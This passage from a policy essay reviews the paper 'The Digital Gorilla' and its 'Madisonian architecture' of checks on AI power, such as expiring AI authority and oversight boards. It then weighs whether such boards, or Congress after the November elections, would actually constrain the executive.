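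### The Madisonian architecture in *The Digital Gorilla*

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend the idea of mutual checks from overseers to society as a whole. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside the people, the state and businesses. They argue that AI now exercises enough power for institutional designers to account for it separately, but don't claim that it is conscious or a legal person. They aim to prevent any of the four from having final authority everywhere.

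The proposed "Madisonian architecture" has two layers. The distributed layer is meant to preserve freedom and experiment. Communities could veto the use of an AI system locally, and public, private and open-source developers would compete. People could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and an AI system's authority to decide would expire unless renewed. The centralised layer is meant to prevent disasters. It would include independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, legal duties for those who deploy AI, a ban on AI making certain decisions, such as criminal sentencing, and publicly controlled AI infrastructure.

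Expiry dates help guard against a selfish official. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that emergency powers tend to become permanent and that AI worsens the problem by making surveillance cheap. They recommend that emergency uses of AI end automatically and that independent boards be able to revoke them earlier. If the same rule had applied to the June export controls, Anthropic would have known when they would end, and the Commerce Department would have had to justify any extension.

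The paper is less convincing about why these bodies would resist anyone. An oversight board with subpoenas has the means that Madison required, but if the president appoints its members and can dismiss them, their ambitions will give them reason to side with the president. Treating AI as a separate actor doesn't create a rival either, because the state and businesses own and direct the systems, and a model that the Pentagon controls adds to the Pentagon's power instead of checking it.

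Congress can already issue subpoenas, control spending and write rules for AI into the annual defence and intelligence bills. It will also have a motive to do so, because Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. They can investigate the framework without the president's consent, though he could veto a bill that took away the executive's gatekeeping power. Their motive is partisan and would fade if one party later held both the presidency and Congress. A law passed before then could give the minority party on each oversight committee its own right to see the framework, the list of trusted partners and the logs.
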